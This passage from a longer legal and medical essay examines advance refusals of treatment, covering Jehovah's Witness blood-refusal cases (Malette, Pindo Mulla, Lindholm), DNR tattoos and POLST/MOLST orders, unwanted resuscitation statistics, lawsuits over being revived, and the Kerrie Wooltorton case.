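Siebrasse, writing after the trial but before the appeal, thought this unfair to Shulman. He distinguished a rational doubt from a reasonable one. A judge reading the evidence in a courtroom might see no rational basis for doubting the card, but a reasonable person faced with a dying woman might still have doubted it. He pointed to at least sixteen American cases in which patients had refused blood while conscious. In eleven of them judges ordered the transfusion anyway, and some admitted that they could not let the patient die. In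 a case much like Mrs Malette's, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had held that only a conscious decision made at the time could outweigh medical necessity. Siebrasse considered that rule too broad, because it could require a doctor to transfuse a patient whose wishes nobody reasonably doubted.

The American cases are good evidence that people find it very hard to honour a refusal when someone is dying in front of them, but weaker evidence that the refusals were doubtful. By Siebrasse's count, the courts had found only two of the sixteen patients less than fully competent, though other cases involved pregnant women or mothers of young children. If judges overrule patients who are awake and speaking, a written refusal would have very little protection under a standard based on how an emergency feels to the person in charge.

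Shulman's lawyer also argued that the ruling left doctors open to a claim whatever they did. The patient could sue if they gave blood, and her family could sue if they withheld it, since the family might say that she would have accepted blood at the last moment. Robins answered that the family's claim must fail, because people who carry such cards accept the consequences, and neither they nor their dependants can later say that a card did not reflect their true wishes. This puts the risk of an outdated card on the person carrying it, whereas the Missouri rule in *Cruzan* guards against that risk by demanding stronger proof.

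The damages are harder to defend than the finding of battery. Siebrasse argued that a court should compare Mrs Malette's position with the one she would have been in if Shulman had withheld the blood. She would probably have died, so the award implied that she was $20,000 worse off alive. Robins accepted that the argument for a nominal sum had some force, but he thought the amount was within the permissible range. Siebrasse's comparison treats her survival as a benefit that offsets her distress, but she had refused in advance to be saved by that means. It would be odd if a doctor could owe her less because the treatment achieved a result that she had said did not justify it. That supports an award of damages, but it doesn't explain why they should be $20,000 rather than a much smaller sum.

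### Must a refusal be informed?

On appeal, Shulman mainly argued that doctors must explain the risks of going without a treatment before a patient's refusal can bind them, just as they must explain the risks of a treatment before a patient agrees to it. Nobody could explain these risks to Mrs Malette, so he argued that she had not made an "informed refusal" of blood in this emergency and that his duty was to treat her like any other patient. This argument did not depend on doubts about her particular card.

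The argument is attractive because consenting and refusing look like two answers to the same question. The trial judge rejected it outright, holding that the right to refuse does not depend on understanding the risks. Siebrasse agreed with him on this point, although he thought Shulman should have won. He relied on *Reibl v. Hughes*, a 1980 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. Under that decision, a doctor who obtains consent without properly explaining the risks may be liable for negligence but not for battery, because the patient did consent. Siebrasse reasoned that a poorly informed refusal is likewise still a refusal, and a doctor who ignores it commits battery. (Robins wrote elsewhere in his judgment that a doctor who fails to inform a patient is liable in battery, which is difficult to reconcile with *Reibl* as Siebrasse reads it.)

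Robins found it unnecessary to decide whether the law recognises a doctrine of informed refusal. Shulman could not have breached any general duty to advise patients, since he had no chance to give advice. The lack of advice also could not cancel instructions that Mrs Malette had written for a situation in which nobody could advise her. If Shulman's argument had succeeded, a card like hers could never have bound a doctor who found its owner unconscious.

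The judgment also relied on what she had refused and why. Blood transfusion is a single procedure that most people understand. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that if they accept blood they lose their chance of resurrection and eternal life, and a doctor's estimate of the chance of surviving without it has little bearing on that belief. Robins's reasoning would be less persuasive if a card refused artificial ventilation and the person who signed it had imagined years on a machine, but then needed one for two days after an operation. A short conversation with a doctor might well have changed that decision. Robins said he was not deciding about terminally ill patients, patients in a vegetative state or people who wished to end their lives.

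### Three documents and a fax

Rosa Pindo Mulla took far more trouble than Mrs Malette to put her refusal on record. She is an Ecuadorian Jehovah's Witness who lives in Soria, in the Spanish region of Castile and Leon. In 2017 doctors found a fibroid, a benign growth, in her womb and advised surgery. The European Court of Human Rights' *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024) describes three documents that she signed over the next year:

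- In August 2017 she made an advance directive refusing blood even if doctors thought it necessary to save her life. Three witnesses signed it, and she lodged it in the regional register. The national register also held it.
- On the same day she signed a power of attorney, again before three witnesses. It repeated the refusal and named two friends to represent her. She says she carried it with her.
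- On 6 June 2018, when she was in hospital in Soria with heavy bleeding, a gynaecologist proposed a transfusion. She refused on the hospital's consent form, and both of them signed it.

The next morning a haematologist warned her that she could die if the bleeding got worse again, and noted that she still refused. In two days her haemoglobin had fallen from 12.2 to 4.7 grams per decilitre. The hospital decided to send her about 240 kilometres by ambulance to La Paz, a hospital in Madrid known for treating patients without using blood. She agreed, expecting the doctors there to block the arteries that fed the fibroid instead of operating.

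The ambulance set off soon after noon. Its doctor spoke to La Paz by telephone and warned that Ms Pindo Mulla might arrive in a state of collapse. She told a doctor at La Paz that she refused blood. At 12.36 three anaesthetists at La Paz sent a fax to the duty judge, who handles urgent applications. They wrote that a Jehovah's Witness was on her way with active bleeding and very little haemoglobin, and that she had "verbally expressed her rejection of all types of treatment". They asked the judge how to proceed but did not give the patient's name or age.

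The fax was wrong about what she had refused, since she would accept any treatment except blood. It also gave the impression that she had refused only verbally, which mattered because the Spanish courts later held that a refusal of treatment must be in writing.

The judge consulted a forensic doctor, who had only the fax to go on. The doctor confirmed that the patient's life was in danger and added that nobody knew whether she was able to give or refuse consent. The local prosecutor saw no "reliable evidence" of a refusal and did not oppose treatment. At 1.36 p.m., an hour after the fax, the judge authorised any medical or surgical measures necessary to save the patient's life. By then, her signed refusal of blood had been reported as a spoken refusal of all treatment, and then discounted for lack of reliable evidence.

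When the judge made the order, she did not know about the consent form from the night before or the directive in two official registers. Nobody had given her the names of the friends who could speak for the patient, or told her that the patient was awake in the ambulance and, according to its records, "conscious, orientated and cooperative".

When Ms Pindo Mulla reached La Paz, the staff gave her the highest score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, meaning she was fully alert. The doctors judged that she needed surgery at once. They did not ask for her consent, tell her about the judge's order or explain which operation they planned. She still expected the artery procedure, and she did not repeat her refusal or mention her documents. At three o'clock they took her into the operating theatre, where they removed her womb. She bled heavily during the operation, and they gave her three transfusions.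 She learned the next day which operation they had performed and that they had given her blood.

The Spanish government argued that severe anaemia can impair judgment without any visible sign, and that the doctors had only a few minutes, too little time to test hers. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why nobody looked for her directive. If she could still decide, the doctors needed to ask her, and if she could not, Spanish law bound them to follow the directive she had made for that situation.

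The Spanish courts did not resolve this difficulty either. Ms Pindo Mulla later sent the duty judge copies of all three documents and asked her to set the order aside, but the judge refused. On appeal, a provincial court said she had been able to express her wishes at the time of the operation, so the directive did not apply. It upheld the judge's order because the copy of the consent form in the court file lacked her signature. She said the hospital in Soria had given her that copy. In 2020 the hospital gave her one with both signatures, and nobody has explained the difference. The Constitutional Court declined to examine her case.

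### What the Grand Chamber requires

In September 2024 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, a panel of seventeen judges, held unanimously that Spain had violated Pindo Mulla's right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, read in the light of her freedom of religion. Paragraphs 146 to 150 of the judgment explain how to reconcile a patient's refusal with the state's duty to protect life in an emergency, a question the Court had not considered before.

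They started from the position that a competent adult may refuse treatment even if the refusal is fatal. But this right is part of the right to private life, which is qualified, meaning that a state may limit it for certain reasons, such as the protection of health. When someone is in real and imminent danger of death, the state also has a duty to take appropriate steps to protect that person's life. The authorities therefore have to make sure that a refusal of life-saving treatment meets several conditions:

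- The patient made the decision freely and had the legal capacity to make it.
- The patient was aware of what the decision implied.
- The medical staff know that the decision exists.
- The refusal is clear, specific and unambiguous, and applies to the present circumstances.
- It represents the patient's current position.

If there are reasonable grounds to doubt any of these points in an emergency, the doctors, or a court that has to decide, must first make reasonable efforts to remove the doubt. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances and partly on national law. If the doubt remains, the duty to protect life prevails, and doctors do not fail to respect the patient's autonomy by giving urgent life-saving treatment.

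This is not simply a preference for treatment, because a doctor who is in doubt and has five minutes to spare must use them to try to resolve the doubt. Ms Pindo Mulla's doctors had known about her transfer since the morning and could have asked her directly from the moment she arrived. The judges accepted that the duty judge had very little time and could hardly have involved the patient in the decision. In their view, that made it all the more important for others to give the duty judge adequate information.

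The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in how the authorities reached the decision to give Ms Pindo Mulla transfusions. The duty judge had lacked essential information, nobody had properly considered whether the patient was able to decide for herself, and the later proceedings had not corrected these failures. The court did not hold that the transfusions themselves violated the Convention, or say how the duty judge should have decided with full information. It also declined to question the doctors' view that surgery was urgent, partly because Ms Pindo Mulla had not challenged it in the Spanish courts.

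Several judges wrote separately. Judge Elósegui, who had spent fifteen years on a Spanish hospital's ethics committee, agreed with the result and went through the mistakes one by one. She rejected the excuse that the two hospitals were in different regions, and wrote that doctors must consult a conscious patient even when the patient's haemoglobin level is low. She also called for every hospital in Spain to have access to the directives in the national register.

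Judge Ktistakis, joined by Judge Mourou-Vikström, also voted for a violation but thought the judgment too paternalistic. He objected to the weight it gave to the state's duty to protect Ms Pindo Mulla, because she had not relied on the right to life and had not endangered anyone else. He would have stated plainly that the principle of self-determination governed the case.

Eight judges, led by Judge Seibert-Fohr, agreed that there was a violation but voted against paying Ms Pindo Mulla anything for her distress. The other nine awarded her €12,000. The eight stressed that the fault was procedural and that the doctors had saved her life. They feared a chilling effect on emergency medicine if every transfusion that later proved unwelcome violated the Convention. They also pointed out that when the court asked whether she had been prepared to die, her representative answered that she wished to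 live.

That answer doesn't count against her refusal. According to the judgment, her counsel added that she understood her choice might be fatal and was ready to accept the consequences. Mrs Malette had not wanted to die either, and both women wanted every treatment except blood.

### A Danish refusal that nobody doubted

The Grand Chamber left states free to decide whether advance refusals bind doctors. Its researchers had surveyed 39 other European countries and found that 17 formally recognised advance directives, 7 more required doctors to respect a clear earlier refusal but had no detailed rules about it, and 15 had no specific provisions. Spain had chosen to make directives binding, and the judges held that a state which sets up such a system should make it work for patients who use it correctly.

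Denmark had made a different choice. *Lindholm and the Estate after Leif Lindholm v. Denmark* (2024), which the European Court of Human Rights decided seven weeks after Ms Pindo Mulla's case, concerns a 67-year-old Jehovah's Witness who fell through a roof in September 2014. Leif Lindholm was taking a blood thinner, and he bled into his chest and around his brain. He was confused when he reached the main hospital and lost consciousness the next day. He was carrying a directive, signed in 2012, refusing blood. Two years before that, while conscious and in hospital with serious internal bleeding, he had refused a transfusion against his doctors' advice.

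His family told the staff about all this and objected to a transfusion whenever it came up. For two days the doctors tried to treat him without one, using drugs to reduce the bleeding and help his body make blood. His haemoglobin still fell to about a third of its earlier level, and the pressure in his brain rose. On the third day after the accident, the chief physician ordered one bag of blood. He later testified that he had never doubted what the family said about Mr Lindholm's wishes, but had to follow the medical rules. Mr Lindholm died a month later from a cause unrelated to the transfusion.

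Under the Danish Health Act as it then stood, a refusal of blood bound doctors only if the patient made it during the current illness, after a health professional had explained the consequences. Doctors had to take an earlier directive into account, but they could override it to save an unconscious patient's life. The Ontario judges had rejected almost exactly this requirement when Shulman argued for it.

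A majority of the Danish High Court found that the transfusion had violated Mr Lindholm's rights, because there was no reasonable doubt about what he wanted. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, and seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. They held that the Convention does not require states to make advance refusals binding. The doctors had complied with Danish law by taking the directive seriously and giving blood only when they believed he would otherwise die.

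This is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Grand Chamber's test. In paragraph 149 the judges allowed doctors to override a refusal if they had reasonable grounds to doubt it, and Mr Lindholm's doctor had no doubts. The doubts came from the legislature in 1998, when the Danish health minister told parliament that an unconscious patient might, if awake, have preferred to go on living, and that documenting patients' settled wishes would be unmanageable. Robins had dismissed much the same worries as speculation when a doctor raised them about one woman.

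A legislature, unlike a doctor, has to make one rule for many patients and may accept that it will be wrong for some of them. The Spanish government said at the hearing in Ms Pindo Mulla's case that some patients at La Paz changed their minds when they realised they might die. If this happens often, the Danish rule saves people who would have wanted blood. But the government gave no figures, and a patient who changes her mind while awake can say so.

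The rule disadvantages people like Mr Lindholm. He could have made a binding refusal only by listening to a doctor's explanation after his accident, and he was never well enough to do that. His widow argued that the law discriminated against Jehovah's Witnesses. The judges accepted that the law might affect them more than other people, but held that the protection of health justified it.

### Mrs Malette's card in Strasbourg

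The European Court of Human Rights would have to begin with the national law that applied to Mrs Malette's card. In Castile and Leon, an advance directive needs a notary, an authorised official or three witnesses, so her card would not have qualified as one. In Denmark in 2014, it would have been a factor for the doctor to consider. The Netherlands and Poland have no formal requirements, and doctors there must respect an earlier refusal if it is specific enough. After *Lindholm*, all these arrangements are probably compatible with the Convention.

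If the card came from a country where it could bind a doctor, it would easily meet some of the Grand Chamber's conditions. Shulman knew about it before he gave any blood, and the card ruled out one treatment in all circumstances, including a car crash. Nothing suggested that Mrs Malette had lacked capacity or that anyone had forced her to sign. She had declared that she understood the implications, although no doctor was known to have discussed them with her.

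The missing date causes more trouble, because a refusal has to represent the patient's current position. The judges relied here on the official commentary to the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights. The commentary gives the example of a wish expressed so long ago that medicine has since advanced, and nobody can tell whether an undated card records such a wish. Robins's inference from her carrying the card is sensible, though people do keep old cards in their purses.

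The two courts might disagree about how to treat the remaining uncertainty. In Ontario the card is valid unless there is evidence against it. The Grand Chamber's wording can be read in two ways. The phrase "reasonable grounds to doubt" is close to Robins's test, and on that reading Shulman's four questions would fail in Strasbourg as they did in Ontario. But the judges also wrote that the authorities must ensure a refusal meets the conditions, and that life comes first if a doctor cannot establish what the patient wants. On that reading someone has to show that the refusal is sound, and an undated, unwitnessed card might not be enough.

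Even then, Shulman would have had to make reasonable efforts to settle his doubts. He could not do much while Mrs Malette was bleeding in the X-ray department. Three hours later, however, her daughter, also a Jehovah's Witness, came and told him that her mother would refuse the blood. For Robins this only confirmed a refusal that already bound Shulman, and he declined to say what effect a relative's own decision would have. Judges applying the Grand Chamber's test might give the daughter's arrival more importance. They could excuse the blood Shulman gave before she came and still find that he had no good reason to continue afterwards. Criticising the trial judgment, Siebrasse argued that if the refusal became valid only when the daughter confirmed it, Shulman should have paid only for the harm done by the later blood, which must have been minimal.

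## Do-not-resuscitate orders in an emergency

In the summer of 2017 an unconscious 70-year-old man arrived at Jackson Memorial Hospital in Miami with the words "Do Not Resuscitate" tattooed on his chest, along with what looked like his signature. He had chronic lung disease, diabetes, an irregular heartbeat and a high blood alcohol level. He carried no identification, and the staff could not find his family. Mrs Malette's doctor had at least been able to read her name and her reason for refusing on her card.

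Gregory Holt, a critical care doctor, and three colleagues described the case that November in a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine. According to ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, they first decided to try to save the man, on the principle of "not choosing an irreversible path when faced with uncertainty". They gave him antibiotics, fluids, drugs to raise his blood pressure, and help with breathing through a mask, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. They also consulted the hospital's ethicists, who advised them to honour the tattoo. The ethicists thought the doctors could reasonably infer that the man meant it, and that ignoring it could be seen as "standing on ceremony". The doctors then wrote a DNR order, a medical order not to try to restart his heart or breathing. Social workers obtained a copy of his official DNR order on file with the Florida health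 department, and it agreed with the tattoo. He got worse overnight and died without anyone attempting resuscitation.

The first decision was less drastic than it sounds, because the man's heart was still beating. A DNR order forbids only cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions, assisted breaths and electric shocks that rescuers use when someone's heart has stopped. The doctors could give antibiotics and fluids while the ethicists deliberated, and stop the treatment later. If his heart had stopped in the ambulance, the crew would have had a minute or two to choose between CPR and letting him die, with nobody to consult.

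Cooper and Aronowitz (2012), in *DNR Tattoos*, had already described a patient for whom the ethicists' inference would have been wrong. The patient, a 59-year-old man admitted for a leg amputation, had "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest but told staff that he wanted resuscitation, though not prolonged attempts. The tattoo was the penalty for losing a drunken poker bet with other hospital workers when he was younger. He turned down a suggestion to have it removed because he did not think anyone would take it seriously.

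Kenneth Goodman, one of the ethicists in Miami, defended the advice in WGBH's *When a tattoo means life or death literally* (2018). He argued that a man may sign a form and forget about it, but he sees his tattoo whenever he looks in a mirror, so doctors who take a piece of paper at face value should do the same with a tattoo. Justice Robins had drawn a similar inference from Mrs Malette's card, but a tattoo takes money and trouble to remove, so keeping one is weaker evidence of what a person wants. The poker player had seen his for years and kept it. The Miami man, however, had spelled out the words and apparently signed them, so his tattoo is less likely to have come from a bet.

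Other doctors criticised Holt's team for opposite reasons. In *More on an Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo*, Blumenthal, Beamer and colleagues (2018) found it "most troubling" that the team had planned to override such a prominent wish. They argued that no advance directive is safe if doctors may override it because the patient might have changed his mind. In ACEP Now's *Do Not Resuscitate Tattoos* (2018), emergency physicians called the ethicists' advice questionable. Besides wondering whether the patient has changed his mind, a doctor may doubt that he ever meant a tattoo as an instruction, and the poker player's case shows that this doubt is reasonable. Holt told WHYY that the tattoo "gave us more pause than help". He wanted emergency staff to have immediate access to official forms.

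### What the patient signs and what the doctor signs

A DNR order comes from a clinician, whereas an advance refusal like Mrs Malette's card comes from the patient. The Ohio State Bar Association's *Law Facts* (2014) describes a DNR order as a medical order that, unlike a living will, must be written by a physician or another authorised person. Nurses and ambulance crews can follow it like other medical orders, without interpreting the patient's words.

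An advance refusal needs the patient's signature and, in some places, witnesses. In a hospital, a DNR order may be only a chart entry that the doctor makes after talking to the patient. An order for use outside a hospital may need the patient's signature as well. KevinMD (2017), a website for clinicians, describes a DNR order that both doctor and patient sign.

Many seriously ill Americans have a broader set of orders that goes with them from home to ambulance to hospital. Ethicists in Oregon designed the first such form in 1994 and called it POLST, for Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment. *Paramedic use of the Physician Order for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST)* (Breyre, Sporer and colleagues, 2022) reports that every American state now has some version. The first part of California's form is a choice for or against CPR if the patient's heart and breathing stop. The second part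 offers full treatment, selective treatment or treatment for comfort only if the patient still has a pulse or is breathing, so a patient can refuse CPR and still ask for full treatment in other emergencies.

New York's version is called MOLST. The New York State Department of Health's *Medical Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment (MOLST)* (2025) requires the practitioner who issues the orders to sign them and base them on the patient's current condition, values and wishes. If the patient cannot decide, the practitioner relies on a relative's or appointed agent's understanding of those wishes. A form can therefore be valid without the patient having competently refused treatment.

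The clinician's involvement partly answers Shulman's objection that nobody had explained the risks to Mrs Malette. It also creates a danger that a doctor could write an order the patient never agreed to. In *Navigating legal disputes involving do not resuscitate orders*, Alexander, Tellner and Norwood (2025) describe a Nevada man who sued a physician for withholding lifesaving care from his parent because of such an order. The appeal court thought he had a negligence case but dismissed it because he had not filed a document that the state requires before a malpractice suit. In 2025, a Wisconsin jury cleared a hospital accused of creating a DNR order for a 19-year-old with COVID-19.

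### What an ambulance crew can check

An emergency crew treating someone whose heart has stopped can look for a DNR form or bracelet, check it for a name and signature, and phone a doctor, but they can't question the patient or find out whether the patient recently had second thoughts. Some states have tried to make the check quick. Ohio law provides for standard DNR identification and requires crews to withhold CPR from anyone who has it, according to Stark County, Ohio. Oregon has an online registry that every emergency doctor in the state can search, according to Holt in the University of Miami's *‘Do Not Resuscitate’ Tattoo Raises Ethical Issues*.

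In Japan, which has no national law on DNR orders, the check can be much slower. *Do-Not-Attempt-Resuscitation Orders in Older Adult Patients With Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Toyosaki, Ueno and Sasaki, 2025) lists the conditions under which Tokyo's crews may withhold CPR. The patient must be an adult near the end of life who planned for this in advance and does not want CPR, and the circumstances must be like those the patient foresaw. The family doctor must confirm all of this. In a survey of 1,079 Japanese ambulance technicians, 38% reported difficulty reaching the patient's doctor while they were giving CPR.

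Crews seem able to read a form once they have it. Breyre and colleagues gave 118 paramedics in the San Francisco Bay Area six fictional cases, each with a mock POLST. Between 96% and 100% correctly identified the level of treatment the patient had chosen, although only 40% had received formal training. The paramedics had more trouble applying the form. In one case, a hospice patient with cancer was short of breath and did not want to go to hospital, but 13 of the 118 would have taken her anyway. Afterward, 36% agreed that the form was confusing. None of the fictional patients was in cardiac arrest, and the paramedics had time to think, so the test cannot show how often crews would misapply a DNR order under pressure.

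### How often people receive CPR they had refused

The largest count comes from Japan, where ambulance crews mostly work for municipal fire departments. Tanabe, Hongo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation gap in prehospital termination-of-resuscitation policies for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, surveyed all 791 departments about the year 2024, and 561 answered. Of these, 391 had attended at least one cardiac arrest in someone with a known wish not to have CPR. They reported 3,442 such patients, about 4% of all the cardiac arrests they attended. Among the 3,308 with usable data, crews took 2,352 (71%) to hospital with CPR still under way. This figure excludes patients for whom crews started CPR but stopped at the scene.

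Some departments had a policy that allowed crews to withhold or stop CPR once they had confirmed the patient's wishes. These departments took 46% of these patients to hospital with CPR under way, while departments without one took 82%. Tanabe and colleagues warn that the policies may not explain the difference, since departments that adopt them may also have closer supervision by doctors or different local habits. Of the 151 departments that had a policy and supplied usable figures, 78 never applied it that year, although 35 of those 78 had at least three relevant patients.

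They may have had good reasons in some cases. The survey did not cover whether each patient met the local conditions, and most regional policies excluded injuries, drowning and choking. More than two-thirds also excluded patients whose families strongly requested CPR, which in effect lets a relative overrule the patient. Only 21% of the patients had anything in writing.

Kuroda, Ito and Uemura (2024), in *Unwanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation against patients’ “Do Not Attempt Resuscitation” orders*, reviewed earlier Japanese research that found even higher figures. In Sagamihara, 43 of 45 patients with DNR orders received CPR, and in Okayama 120 of 122 did. They trace the problem partly to a 1948 law that requires crews to start CPR and take the patient to hospital, and doesn't mention DNR orders. Only a doctor may pronounce someone dead, so a crew that stops may have to wait with the body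 until one arrives.

Families often call an ambulance because they do not know what else to do. In 2017 crews answered 2,015 calls in which the caller then asked them not to attempt CPR. Some technicians respond with a "slow code", a deliberately half-hearted resuscitation. In one survey, 155 of 243 admitted doing this. A slow code still imposes treatment on patients who refused it, and it is a poor attempt to save any who did want to live.

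It is less clear how many of these patients had refused CPR themselves. Toyosaki and colleagues examined the records of 142 people aged 65 or over whose hearts had stopped before they reached a Tokyo university hospital between 2016 and 2018. Twenty-three had DNR orders, but only one order was in writing, and relatives had made 16. In at least two cases, ambulance staff confirmed the order by telephone, possibly by asking a relative who had never considered the question. The hospital continued CPR on six of the 23, in three cases because the doctors could not confirm the order at first. Another of the six had terminal breast cancer and had refused CPR, but her husband wanted it. The national figure of 71% therefore does not measure how often Japanese crews override competent refusals.

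For *Concordance of End-of-Life Care With End-of-Life Wishes*, Glass, Wang and colleagues (2021) wrote to the next of kin of 2,281 people aged 65 or over who had belonged to a large Californian health system and died in the spring of 2017. They received 715 replies (31%). According to the relatives, 28 of the 74 patients who received CPR in their last year (37.9%) had not wanted it. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 49%. Those 28 patients made up 4.8% of everyone whose relatives answered the question. The study omits patients who were still alive, including any whom CPR had saved and who were glad of it.

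In the study by Glass and colleagues, 13.5% of relatives reported that the patient had been unable to get a treatment the patient wanted, while about 6% reported that the patient had received an unwanted treatment.

### Starting CPR when in doubt

Crews and hospital staff generally start CPR if they are unsure of a patient's wishes, and stop if they confirm a valid order. Kuroda and colleagues describe strict protocols in Tokyo and Saitama, under which crews must start CPR at once in every case and may stop only after consulting the patient's own doctor.

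The main argument for starting CPR is that brain damage begins within minutes. A crew that spends those minutes searching for a form will usually find none, and by then it may be too late to save the patient. In the Japanese survey, about 96% of cardiac arrests involved people with no known objection to CPR. Treatment that has been started can also be stopped, as with Ms B's ventilator.

This last argument is weaker for CPR than for a ventilator, because successful CPR is over once the heart is beating steadily and cannot be undone. If a relative arrives with a valid DNR order ten minutes later, the crew has nothing left to stop. The patient has been revived against their wishes, and may have to live with injuries from the compressions or brain damage from the time without oxygen.

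The medical blogger Skeptical Scalpel describes what happened to Rodney Knoepfle after hospital staff revived him despite his DNR order. He had massive bruises on his chest and upper arms. He later agreed to a pacemaker but never regained his previous health. He needed oxygen all the time and help with everyday activities until he died two years later.

The case for starting resuscitation is therefore strong when a crew does not know whether an order exists. It is much weaker when they are holding a valid order and someone merely suggests that the patient might have changed their mind. The Ontario judges rejected that kind of doubt in Mrs Malette's case. Crews do not always find it easy to follow an order so strictly. *Non-medical factors in prehospital resuscitation decision-making* (Milling, Kjær and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 27 papers and found that bystanders' wishes and emotions, the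 law and crews' own values all influence whether crews resuscitate.

If a health service makes do-not-resuscitate orders easier to confirm, it can revive fewer people against their wishes without asking crews to hesitate over everyone else. Tanabe and colleagues found weak evidence for this. Departments that accepted either a document or a doctor's word applied their do-not-resuscitate policies to an average of 45% of patients with known wishes, compared with 24% in departments that required both. But the comparison covered only 51 departments, and the difference may be due to chance.

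### Suing for being revived

Edward Winter, who was 82, went into an Ohio hospital in May 1988 with chest pains and fainting. His wife had deteriorated badly after an emergency resuscitation, and he did not want that to happen to him. His doctor wrote "No Code Blue" on his chart, meaning that staff should not resuscitate him, but left him attached to a heart monitor. Three days later his heart began beating dangerously fast, and a nurse gave him an electric shock that restored its normal rhythm. When he woke up, he thanked her for saving his life. Two days after that he had a stroke that paralysed his right side. He sued the hospital, and after he died in April 1990 the administrator of his estate, Keith Anderson, continued the case.

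The hospital won *Anderson v. St. Francis-St. George Hospital, Inc.* (1996) in the Ohio Supreme Court by four votes to three. Chief Justice Moyer accepted that medical staff have a legal duty to obey a patient's express refusal, and that Winter would have died without the shock. But he held that courts cannot treat continued life as an injury, because a jury cannot compare the value of living with the value of not living. He also held that the estate could not recover damages for the stroke. The shock had kept Winter alive long enough to have one, he reasoned, but nothing showed that it had caused the stroke in any other way. Because the shock had caused no burns or broken bones, the estate could have claimed only nominal damages for the battery itself, and it had not asked for them.

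On this reasoning, a patient can recover more in damages if the resuscitation injures him, so Winter would have had a better claim if the nurse had burned him. The Ontario judges, by contrast, had let Mrs Malette keep her award for mental suffering. Moyer answered that hospitals would still be deterred by damages for any physical injury and by the risk that staff would lose their licences. Justice Pfeifer dissented. He thought the estate was complaining about the hospital's failure to follow instructions, not about Winter's being alive, and should have had the chance to prove that this failure led to the stroke.

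Winter's thanks to the nurse make it harder for his estate to argue that being revived distressed him at the time, but they do not show that he had consented. He had just woken up and did not yet know that he would have a stroke.

Most American courts that considered such claims also refused to treat unwanted care as an injury deserving compensation, according to Relias Media's *Lawsuits Allege Patients’ End-of-Life Wishes Ignored*. The Supreme Court of Georgia's decision in *Doctors Hospital of Augusta et al. v. Alicea* (2016) was more favourable to patients, although it concerned a ventilator and not CPR. Bucilla Stephenson, aged 91, had an advance directive and had appointed her granddaughter, Jacqueline Alicea, to make medical decisions for her. Alicea alleged that in March 2012 the hospital put Mrs Stephenson on a ventilator against the directive and Alicea's instructions, and that this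 prolonged her life when she was terminally ill and caused her needless pain.

The hospital and the surgeon, Dr Catalano, claimed immunity under a Georgia law that protects those who rely in good faith on an agent's decisions. The judges refused to end the case on that ground. JD Supra reports that they found ample evidence that Catalano was not relying on any decision by Alicea when he ordered the ventilator, and that they left the disputed facts to a jury. They did not find him liable. A lower court had already allowed her battery claim to proceed, according to Horty Springer's *Doctors Hosp. of Augusta, LLC v. Alicea* (2015).

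Since then some patients and families have won money. In 2019 a jury awarded $209,000 for Knoepfle's medical costs and $200,000 for his physical and mental suffering. Relias Media's *EDs Face Legal Trouble if Patient’s Advance Directive Not Followed* mentions several settlements of a million dollars or more. Much still depends on what the patient wrote. In 2023 an Indiana appeal court rejected a battery claim over life-prolonging care for a woman in her nineties. Quarles' *Appellate Court Dismissal on Suit regarding Life-Prolonging Care* explains that her living will refused resuscitation only under certain conditions.

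New York's judges have gone furthest in answering the objection that defeated Winter's estate. Compassion & Choices' *For First Time, New York Court Rules Individuals are Entitled to Damages* quotes an appeal court's ruling in the case of a man named Greenberg. The judges held that "no philosophical guesswork is required" about what is best for a competent adult who has specified when to withhold treatment, if doctors have found that those conditions exist. A jury does not have to decide whether life is worse than death, because the patient has already made that judgment.

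Another New York appeal court, the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, considered emergencies in *Cianci v University of Rochester* (2025). Donald Tuohey had a MOLST form refusing resuscitation, but emergency staff revived him with chest compressions. A jury awarded damages for his pain and suffering. The judges agreed that a hospital can commit malpractice by violating a MOLST, even in an emergency, and rejected the hospital's claim to immunity under state law. But they overturned the verdict because the family's expert witnesses had not established what competent staff should have done. In March 2026 the court refused to reconsider the case or let the family appeal further.

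Thaddeus Pope, a law professor, concludes in *Failing to Follow POLST Is Medical Malpractice* (2025) that the law clearly supports patients with these forms. That is a fair reading of the legal principles. But the staff did not know about Tuohey's form when they began compressions, according to Freeman (2025), in *Defendant Hospital’s Emergency Room Personnel Were Unaware Plaintiff Had Executed a “MOLST”*, and the case lacked evidence on the hardest practical question, which is how thoroughly emergency staff should look for a form while a patient's heart is not beating. Families who sue in future will need an expert who can explain this.

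## Refusing treatment after a suicide attempt

In September 2007 (on the 15th, according to Fox News), Kerrie Wooltorton, a 26-year-old from Norwich, England, wrote a letter to doctors refusing treatment for an act of self-harm she had not yet carried out. She explained that if she called an ambulance, it would be because she did not want to die alone and in pain, not because she wanted treatment. She declared herself "100pc aware of the consequences". Three days later she harmed herself and called an ambulance, which took her to the Norfolk and Norwich University Hospital.

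According to the Lowestoft Journal, Wooltorton had been diagnosed with emotionally unstable personality disorder. The condition, also called borderline personality disorder, involves intense, fast-changing emotions and often self-harm. Doctors had detained her in a psychiatric hospital, but by 2007 she was living in her own home and receiving some treatment from the local mental health trust. She had harmed herself in the same way up to nine times in the previous year, and each time she had accepted the treatment that saved her.

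This time she refused treatment. She was conscious but would say little to the doctors beyond referring them to her letter. Alexander Heaton, the consultant in charge, told the inquest that she was "in no state to resist me" and that he could have forced treatment on her, but felt this would have been assault. He asked another consultant for a second opinion and took advice from the hospital's medical director and its legal adviser. He concluded that she had the capacity to refuse and knew what would happen if she did. The doctors did not treat her, and she died.

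At the inquest in September 2009 the coroner, William Armstrong, agreed with Heaton. He found that Wooltorton had capacity, that her refusal was consistent, and that saving her without her consent would have been unlawful. He also said that treatment would probably have prevented her death, according to the verdict reproduced on LawTeacher, a website for law students.

Newspapers reported the case as the first suicide under a "living will", but her letter probably made no legal difference because the doctors believed that she could still decide for herself. *Management of patients with an advance decision and suicidal behaviour* (Nowland, Steeg and colleagues, 2019), a review of the published discussions, also concludes that the doctors acted on her spoken refusal. McLean (2009), in *Sheila McLean on advance directives and the case of Kerrie Wooltorton*, thought it worth examining what could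 be learned from the case.

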